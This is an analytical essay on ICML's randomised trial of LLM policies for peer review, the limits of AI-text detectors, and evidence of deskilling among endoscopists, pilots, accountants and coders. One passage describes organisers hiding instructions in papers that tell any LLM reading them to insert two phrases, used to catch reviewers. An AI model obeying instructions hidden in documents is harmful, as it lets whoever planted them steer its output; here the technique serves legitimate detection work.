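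The reviewer comparison avoids this problem. It included only reviewers who accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed LLM use. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the strict policy and 912 to the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then found 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group and compared the two groups' reviews of each paper. Differences between papers therefore cannot explain the results.

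### Scores, decisions and length

| Outcome | Papers moved to the strict policy | Papers left under the permissive policy | Reviewer comparison: permissive minus strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Does not apply |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Average length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

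The policies made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions. But with 1,686 papers in the smaller group, the true acceptance rate under the strict policy could be from about two percentage points lower to three points higher than under the permissive one.

Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Area chairs also rated their quality slightly higher in the paper comparison, but not in the reviewer comparison. Length may explain part of the difference in ratings, which fell from 0.08 to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

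In the survey, 76% of reviewers who used LLMs said that doing so had improved their reviews, and 76% said that it had saved time. The trial gives little support to the claim about quality. It did not measure time, so its outcomes would not show any benefit of the permissive policy that came mainly from faster reviewing.

### Three measures of breach

Before submitting a review, each reviewer had to affirm having strictly followed the assigned policy. Three kinds of evidence indicate that many had not.

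| Measure | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks in the papers | 1.5% of reviews flagged | 2.9% of reviews flagged, not all of them breaches |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM | 36.5% of reviewers admitted a forbidden use |
| Text classifier, by the paper's policy | 52.2% of reviews labelled human-written | 37.0% of reviews labelled human-written |

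The organisers hid instructions in each paper that told any LLM reading the file to include two phrases in its output. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance. A person also checked every flagged review. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false match among roughly 53,000 strict-policy reviews at about 1 in 10,000.

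Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the marks flagged 795 strict-policy reviews by 506 reviewers. Fifty-one of the reviewers had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. The conference deleted the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, so co-authors who had broken no rule may have lost their papers too.

The organisers acknowledged that the marks might catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the paper to an LLM and copy its answer into the review. A flag is therefore strong evidence of a breach, but the absence of a flag is very weak evidence of compliance. Under the permissive policy a flag is weaker evidence, because reviewers were allowed to give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text.

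The survey covers LLM use that leaves no mark. Kim and colleagues received replies from 1,311 reviewers, about 7% of the total. Of the 732 who said they had been under the strict policy, 165 admitted using an LLM. If the same rate held among all strict-policy reviewers, roughly 2,900 of them broke the rule, and the marks caught about one in six of those.

People who broke a rule have a reason to skip such a survey or answer falsely, even when it is anonymous. The organisers also excluded reviewers already found to have violated the policy, and reviewers who had won an award for their work were overrepresented among the replies. Weighting the replies to correct for this overrepresentation barely changed the results.

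The survey's list of uses also left out summarising. A reviewer under the permissive policy who had asked for a summary would probably have ticked "understanding the paper", which counts as a permitted use, so the true rate of forbidden use may be higher than 36.5%.

The classifier gives the highest figures for LLM use. Kim's team ran samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It labelled only about half of the reviews of strict-policy papers as human-written. The survey gives a lower figure for LLM use, even though it counts reviewers and the classifier counts reviews. That difference should make the survey's figure higher, because a reviewer who used an LLM for one review out of five counts fully in the survey, but only one of the five reviews should look like AI text.

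Underreporting is a more likely explanation, though the classifier may have labelled some honest reviews as AI text. Some grammar checkers now have AI features, and the strict policy tolerated inadvertent use of these. People who read a lot of AI text may also have started to write like it. So the share of strict-policy reviewers who used an LLM is probably above 22.5%, but the classifier's results aren't enough to show that it was close to half.

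### Text detectors as enforcement

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether conferences could enforce a boundary with an AI-text detector like Pangram. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which no LLM could have written, and had LLMs produce new versions. Some versions were entirely AI-generated, others expanded on a person's main points, and others only polished a person's text. The team then ran five detectors on them.

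On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied requests, Pangram labelled none of the human-written reviews as AI-generated or mixed, and labelled at least 97% of the entirely AI-generated reviews as AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) similarly found near-zero error rates for Pangram on everyday writing such as news, blogs and restaurant reviews.

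Pangram labelled 3.1% of the reviews that AI had only polished as AI-generated, although a rule that allows polishing permits them. A large conference can have 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had used AI only to polish all of them, an error rate of 3% would produce 2,250 false accusations. Pangram also labelled 92.6% of the reviews in which AI had expanded on a person's points as AI-generated, so it could not distinguish reviewers who had supplied the judgements from those who had supplied nothing.

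A total ban is easier to enforce, but most light use would still go unnoticed, because Pangram labelled 74.7% of polished reviews as human-written. Using an LLM only to understand a paper may leave no trace in the text.

If Pangram recognises only about a quarter of polished reviews, polishing alone could explain at most about a quarter of reviews being labelled as AI-generated or mixed. Pangram gave those labels to 65% of reviews from reviewers whom ICML had randomly assigned to the permissive policy. Either many of these reviewers went well beyond light polishing, or Pangram reacts differently to the models and requests they used. Saha's team had kept its polishing light, telling the LLM to preserve the content and discarding versions that grew by more than a quarter.

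Reviewers who ask an LLM only to polish a review can also cross the boundary by accident, because the LLM may add a criticism of its own that they don't notice. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes added new points when asked only to improve the writing, and did so more often if they had the paper. ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to give the LLM the paper, but warned them to watch for embellishments.

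This uncertainty affects claims about how common breaches are. Pangram's makers estimated that AI had generated 21% of reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Saha's team argues that this figure probably includes many reviews written partly by people.

Detectors may be safer to use on longer documents. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, rejected 178 position papers in 2026, 18.4% of those submitted, because Pangram had labelled large parts of them as AI-generated. A paper has many passages to test, while a review of around 350 words usually has only one. If errors were independent, a detector would be very unlikely to flag most passages of a paper that AI had only polished. But the errors may not be independent, because one author's style runs through the whole paper.

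### Why reviewers crossed the line

Of the reviewers who used LLMs, 527 answered a question about whether any of their use might have been inappropriate. Those who thought so commonly blamed too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about the limits. One described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". These reasons are self-reported, and a heavy workload is easier to admit than indifference to the rule. The trial did not vary workload, so it cannot show how many breaches a lighter load would have prevented.

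Some replies describe spillover. One reviewer said the LLM may sometimes have influenced them to change their final judgement, and another no longer felt they completely owned their review. These comments are too few to show how common this was.

The uncertainty about limits had a real basis, because reviewers used LLMs for several tasks that the permissive policy did not mention:

| Use reported by permissive-policy reviewers | Share | Status |
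|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Prohibited |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Prohibited |
| Responding to or evaluating authors' replies | 15.3% | Not addressed |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Prohibited |
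| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

Checking correctness is the most important gap. A reviewer who asks an LLM whether a step in a proof follows may only be trying to understand it. But if the LLM finds a mistake, it has identified a weakness, and soundness is one of the four qualities reviewers must rate. If ICML had classified these checks as a reserved task, at least 40.7% of permissive-policy reviewers would have admitted a breach, instead of 36.5%. By contrast, ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology, explicitly permits tools that help to check proofs.

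ICML also gave area chairs no specific guidance on LLMs. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 47% had used an LLM, and many of those had used it to combine the reviewers' views. Just before the decision, an LLM could therefore have summarised the reviews of a paper whose authors had insisted on the strict policy.

### How large an effect the trial can rule out

The trial compared reviewers by assigned policy, not by actual LLM use, so the near-identical scores do not show that LLM help leaves reviewers' judgement unchanged. Because some strict-policy reviewers used LLMs anyway and some permissive-policy reviewers did not, the difference between the groups understates any effect that LLM use had on the reviewers whose behaviour the policy changed.

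In the reviewer comparison, the average difference in score between the groups was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Average differences outside that range would be hard to reconcile with the data.

Suppose that 100 reviewers are under the permissive policy instead of the strict one, and that this leads 13 of them to use an LLM when they otherwise would not have. The other 87 behave as they would have anyway, so their scores stay the same. If the average for all 100 rises by 0.071, their scores rise by 7.1 points in total. All of this must come from the 13 reviewers, whose scores would have risen by 7.1/13, or about 0.55 points each. The general formula is:

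largest average effect on those whose use changed = limit of the interval ÷ share whose use changed

The answer depends heavily on that share. In the randomised groups, Pangram labelled 48.2% of strict-policy reviews and 35.4% of permissive-policy reviews as human-written, a difference of about 13 percentage points. In the survey, 22.5% of strict-policy reviewers and 91.5% of permissive-policy reviewers reported using an LLM, a difference of 69 points.

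| Share whose use changed | Average effects on score that the trial cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 13% (classifier) | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| 40% (an assumed middle value) | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| 69% (survey) | −0.10 to 0.10 |

An effect of 0.1 points in score would hardly matter, but half a point could, since only one point separates a weak reject from a weak accept. The classifier's figure is also imprecise, because with 500 reviews in each group, the real difference could be as small as 7 percentage points. The trial could then miss an average effect of a full point in score.

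This calculation assumes that the policy affects scores only by changing LLM use, and not, for example, by making reviewers under a ban more careful. It also assumes that permission leads nobody to use LLMs less, and that the share measures the use that matters. The classifier's figure is probably too low for LLM use of any kind, because it misses most polishing and help with understanding. The survey's figure may be too high, partly because strict-policy reviewers had a reason to hide their use and because it includes people who chose their policy as well as those assigned at random. The true share probably lies between the two, so the trial is good evidence against a large average shift in scores but not against a modest one.

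An LLM could also have made some reviewers harsher and others more generous, changing many papers' scores with little effect on the average. The spread of papers' average scores was nearly the same under both policies, which counts somewhat against this, but averaging several reviews hides some of the variation. The trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. Reviewers under the two policies could give the same average score but find different numbers of real mistakes.

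The organisers deleted flagged reviews under the strict policy but not the permissive one, though any bias this introduced is too small to matter much. Even if the deleted reviews had averaged a full point higher than the rest, removing 1.5% of reviews would have lowered the strict-policy average by only about 0.015 points.

The trial is still more reliable on this question than studies that compare reviews after the fact. Russo and colleagues reported in *The AI Review Lottery*, cited in *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026), that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed over 125,000 paper-review pairs and at first saw an apparent systematic link between LLM use in papers and in their reviews. Reviewers who choose to use LLMs may differ from others in experience, generosity or the papers they receive, and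 random assignment removes such differences.

The trial compared a ban on LLMs with a task-level boundary. Its main limitation for judging such boundaries is that it had no group whose members could use LLMs however they liked. It gives some reassurance that permitting help with understanding and polishing does not shift scores much, even when people also break the rule, but it doesn't show whether prohibiting help with judgement achieved anything.

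### A full ban or no ban

The survey asked people which policy they would prefer if reviewers did not fully comply. Only 29 of the 723 who replied said that this would change their preference. Some of the 29 favoured a complete ban, arguing that people gradually stretch any permitted use until the LLM does the whole review. Others wanted to permit broad use and hold reviewers accountable for the quality of their reviews, because restrictions that nobody can enforce mainly "punish honest reviewers".

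The survey gives the first group some support. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM for a reserved task. Under the strict policy, which banned LLMs entirely, only 22.5% admitted using one for any task, so the share admitting reserved use cannot be higher than that. Permission for some tasks may therefore have encouraged use for others. But many reviewers under the permissive policy had asked for it and were probably already keener on LLMs, and reviewers under a total ban may have been less willing to admit use. Comparing only the randomised reviewers would be fairer, but the survey was anonymous, so their answers cannot be separated from the rest.

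A ban could also reduce the number of reviewers. If even half of those who told ICML that they might stop reviewing did so, the rest would have more papers each, and workload is one of the reasons people gave for breaking the rules.

Holding reviewers accountable for quality avoids the need to find out who used an LLM, and many respondents who did not change their preference also suggested it. But it requires someone to recognise a poor review, and the area chairs' possible preference for longer reviews casts some doubt on whether they would. Kim's team also mentions an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted in a paper. An area chair who relies on the reviews may not notice a flaw that every reviewer missed.

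This approach also leaves open whether a person needs to make the judgement. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better than those of well-paid experts "by every measure we could construct". On that evidence, a conference that reserves evaluation for people needs a reason other than quality. Some reviewers in the ICML survey gave one, saying that authors are owed the judgement of their peers regardless of what AI can do.

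ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* falls between these two positions. It requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM alongside the final review. Senior organisers can then check whether the reviewer's judgement changed. A court could do the same if its judges recorded their findings before consulting AI. The check still depends on honesty, because a reviewer could have an LLM write the "original" assessment, which the policy treats as misrepresentation.

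In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR in 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to reviews that people had already written. According to Kim and colleagues, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative. The conference doesn't need a detector for this kind of help, because it supplies the help and knows who received it.

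### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS went further in 2026 by supplying the LLM itself. NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers to use an LLM only on papers for which the conference had specifically allowed it, and to use only the one it provided. Its experiment randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no LLM, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing the condition. Reviewers and authors must both agree to take part.

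The NeurIPS system logs everything reviewers type and every LLM reply. Researchers could therefore see whether someone asked for an explanation of a theorem or a list of weaknesses, which ICML could learn only from people's recollections two months later. They could also count how often structured guidance kept reviewers to particular kinds of help. The log won't include conversations with private chatbots, and reviewers who know the conference is recording them may behave better than usual.

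Each reviewer can have papers in different conditions, so habits formed with the LLM may also carry over to papers reviewed without it, the problem that Wang and Baiocchi identified in such designs. NeurIPS had published no results by early December 2026. Its results will cover a single reviewing season, which is too short to show whether people who rely on LLMs for years become worse at judging papers without them.

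## Skill loss in professions that automated earlier

Reserving a task for people assumes that they can still do it well without AI. Judges and peer reviewers have not used LLMs long enough for anyone to test this assumption. But doctors, pilots and accountants have worked with other kinds of automation, and researchers have studied what some of them can do without it. People in those professions need unaided skill mainly when a system fails, whereas people working under a task-level boundary need it every working day.

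### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

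Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the tool on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

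The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After, with the tool off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
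| After, with the tool on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. If lost skill explains the fall, then in about six of every 100 unaided colonoscopies, doctors missed growths they would have found a few months earlier.

The detection rate for colonoscopies with the tool on is harder to interpret because it is also lower than the rate before the tool arrived. Doctors may have lost some skill that the tool only partly made up for, or a change in patients or workload may have reduced detection on all days. The 2.9-point gap between days with and without the tool is also small enough to be due to chance.

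Earlier trials found that AI raised detection by about eight points on average. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that these trials exaggerated AI's benefit if the doctors in them used it on some days and performed worse on the others. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working unaided in each trial had previously used the tool.

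### What else could explain the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so another change at the centres that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

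Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time per patient. The best check would be the withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out, but the researchers had no data on it.

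The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń's team notes that the later group included more men and more people under sedation, which would normally raise detection. But the later patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and age affects detection much more than sex does. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The analysis accounted for age only by whether patients were 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou thinks differences between the two groups probably still affect the result.

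Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest detection rates before the tool arrived had the largest falls. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The best performers may have had the most skill to lose, but their rates would also have been the most likely to fall by chance.

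Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) add, in their review of AI's effects on human ability, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that other outcomes did not decline significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, as large in proportion as the drop in the detection rate. It missed statistical significance because the number varies so much between patients. The result for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is better evidence for their view. Doctors found these equally often in both periods, although there were only about 90 in total.

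### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. The numbers support this, since the doctors still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without the tool in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If the tool did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation.

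It is more plausible that the doctors changed how they looked at the screen. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń's team cites, participants' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a growth may search less actively when working without it.

Habits may be easier to correct than lost skills, but until someone corrects them, the patient is no better off than if the skills had been lost. A judge who is used to AI summaries could have a similar problem when given a file without one.

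Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that a decline of this kind is necessarily bad. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, they call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. A task-level boundary makes that safety condition harder to meet, because AI is deliberately excluded from the reserved task.

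Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials. That description is fair because, although the fall was real, the study cannot establish that AI caused it.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The next large study found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they lost it. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp and judged it to be 5 millimetres or larger. This measure is quicker to collect than the adenoma rate because it needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

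| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies each) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000 each) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool than before receiving it. However, the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study therefore neither confirms the Polish result nor rules out a similar effect.

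The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to using it, and report that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the results from these six doctors are weak evidence about people who rely on one. The less experienced doctors benefited much more from the tool, so their results are better evidence, but three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final phase.

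Pedersen and colleagues also point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any harm to unaided work may therefore fade once people stop using the tool. This would be good news for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a few months, but less reassuring for a court with a task-level boundary, where judges would switch between aided and unaided work every day, much as the Polish doctors did.

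Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied doctors who switched in this way for much longer. A hospital in Yokohama installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. After matching similar patients, the researchers compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before the AI was installed maintained their high rates, and the others showed no significant change.

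This study is the best evidence against lasting harm, but it covers only one hospital and excludes beginners. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the tool.

The detection rate may be a poor guide to whether doctors are finding the dangerous growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Yokohama data, notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so patients with more serious disease may have been sent to the rooms without AI.

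Together, the three studies do not settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one clinical study, the Polish one, with direct evidence of deskilling from AI. An effect of a few percentage points is still possible. The Polish and Japanese results could both be right if hospitals differ in how much their doctors come to rely on the tool.

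### What airline pilots remember

Aviation has a longer record, and its studies distinguish between kinds of skill. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but were much worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

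Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers now do much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator to find out how this had affected their skills. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average.

The 16 pilots flew some stretches without the autopilot and others without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, and they rarely left their assigned course. They had the most trouble after abandoning a landing, when they missed up to 38% of their speed targets, depending on how much guidance they had. Only two ever practised with both systems off.

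Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route, the pilots had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do in training but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment and reach the first beacon. After that, many lost track of where they were or what came next:

- four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart;
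- seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing;
- three descended below the minimum altitude;
- six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one pilot finished without any of the mistakes that the researchers recorded.

Casner and colleagues also introduced faults and disabled the warning system that would normally have identified them. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters. All five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven who had checked. In another test, a blockage made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall alarm sounded, warning that the wings were about to lose lift. Half of the pilots set off this alarm at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

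During the flights, the researchers asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. This is plausible but still a guess, since the study had only 16 pilots and did not test the effect of making some of them pay closer attention.

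The study also had no test results for these pilots from before they flew automated aircraft. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults, and three of the 16 did not report considerable training in it. But the contrast between steering and keeping track matches the 1971 experiment, in which the researchers first trained everyone to the required standard.

A judge who works from summaries still decides every case and writes reasons, just as these pilots could still steer. But the judge no longer follows the story through the file, notices that a letter is missing or checks one document against another. These tasks are closer to keeping track of a flight than to steering, and the pilots' skills in keeping track held up badly.

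### Hand-flying under a stricter test

Casner's team counted a course deviation only when the needle had reached the end of its scale. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues used the tighter limit that pilots must meet to keep their licences. They picked 57 pilots from one European airline, nearly all at random, because pilots who volunteer for such tests tend to be good at them. In the simulator, the autopilot failed shortly before landing and the pilots had to fly the approach by hand.

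| Pilots | Average flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days | Outside the licensing limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 long-haul captains | 15,020 | 3.4 | 7 (26%) |
| 30 short-haul first officers | 3,374 | 16.6 | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times as much experience but did worse. They were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their recent simulator sessions mainly on making decisions as commanders, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann separated some of these factors in *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Recent practice predicted precision much better than total experience or the time since flight school did.

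Even well-learned hand skills lose some precision without regular use, and a long career does not prevent this. That is a reason to doubt that senior judges can safely use AI just because they learned the work without it.

Pilots may not notice their own skills declining. In a study described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots rated their own instrument flying highly, then performed all five basic manoeuvres below the standard required for a US airline pilot's certificate. A court would therefore learn little by asking its judges whether they could still work without AI.

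### Air France 447

Haslbeck and colleagues name two accidents as prominent signs of poor manual flying, one of them the loss of Air France flight 447. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, now flying by hand, stalled the aircraft and did not recover. All 228 people on board died. Casner presented pilots with the same kind of problem in a simulator, using blocked sensors.

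The accident is weaker evidence of skill loss than it may seem, because the co-pilots may never have had the skill they needed. France's accident investigators reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had received no in-flight training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Automation had made this gap in training easy to overlook, because pilots didn't have to fly manually at that altitude on an ordinary flight.

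### Does practice without automation work?

Aviation authorities have long set minimum levels of practice. Under US rules, as Casner and colleagues describe them, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after only six months. The shorter limit reflects the finding that thinking skills fade faster. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote hand-flying where appropriate, and Inside Science reported that some airlines were encouraging pilots to switch off the automation occasionally.

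The case for such practice rests mostly on comparisons like Haslbeck's, in which pilots who had flown more recently flew better. None of the aviation studies described here randomly assigned some pilots to extra practice and tested them later, but they do suggest that the type of practice matters.

Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, since the display still shows the pilot what to do. Likewise, a judge who reads the full file with AI highlighting on gets some practice, but not at finding the important passages.

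Rehearsing familiar problems may not help with unfamiliar ones either. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better when instruments failed in Casner's study, possibly because the training covers only a few well-known failures. All the pilots in Haslbeck's study had four simulator sessions a year, yet a quarter of the long-haul captains flew outside the limits. Four sessions may be too few, or the captains' sessions may have included too little hand-flying.

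People also need to feel safe practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes the decline in flying skills partly to restrictive airline policies and to pilots' fear that flight-monitoring software will flag a mistake. Judges might similarly avoid working without AI if it made them slower and their court published how quickly each judge closed cases.

In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with AI switched off and measuring doctors' performance with and without it separately. Separate measurement is clearly useful, because a combined figure would hide a decline in unaided work. Scheduled periods without AI are less certain to succeed. The Polish centres already had the tool off for nearly half of their colonoscopies, and unaided detection still fell. If the doctors had stopped searching actively, taking the tool away on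 some days was not enough to make them start again. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Mori says there is no established remedy for deskilling yet.

### Accountants who lost their software

Office work has much less evidence of this kind, because few employers take software away after people have come to depend on it. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, and colleagues described one case in a 2018 study. According to Scientific American, a group of accountants who lost an automated system after using it continuously for more than ten years had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

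The accountants' work is closer to a judge's than a pilot's is, since accountants also apply rules to documents. The system did not use AI, so this kind of skill loss can happen without an LLM. But nobody had tested the accountants before they started using the system, and a single workplace cannot show how common the problem is. After ten years, it is also impossible to tell when the accountants lost the knowledge, and they might have forgotten most of it in the first year.

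In the accounting case, the software did the whole of each task. A task-level boundary is meant to prevent this by keeping people at work on the tasks reserved for them. The accounting case is therefore a warning mainly about permitted tasks, and about reserved tasks that depend on knowledge people used to pick up while doing the permitted ones. For example, a judge who has not built a chronology for ten years may no longer know which dates in a building dispute are usually in doubt.

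Rinta-Kahila expects a different problem for people who start work after AI has taken over the basic tasks. They may never learn the foundations of their profession, in law as well as accounting and programming.

### Learners who never gain the skill

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested how using AI affects what software engineers learn from a task, Scientific American reports. All 52 engineers in the study did a basic coding task and could search the web and read instructions. A randomly chosen half also used an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what the task had taught them. The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

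Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. However, the engineers who used AI completed the work but learned less from it, which is different from losing an ability they already had. The quiz followed a single exercise, so the trial does not show whether the AI group would have caught up with more experience. Still, their scores suffered most on finding errors, a skill people need when checking AI's work.

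A 2025 experiment on essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues points the same way but is less reliable. Its 54 participants wrote with an LLM, with a search engine or with no help. In the first session, 83% of those with an LLM could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most because a published comment has documented problems with its analysis. Remembering an essay is also different from being able to write one, although it would be a serious failing for a judge not to know what the judgment said.

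Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills in arithmetic operations and problem-solving. They hypothesise that LLMs might be different because a calculator leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while an LLM can compose the whole answer. This distinction fits the example court's tasks quite well. A tool that adds up the builder's invoices works like a calculator, but one that summarises the file takes over selecting what matters, which a new judge needs to learn to do.

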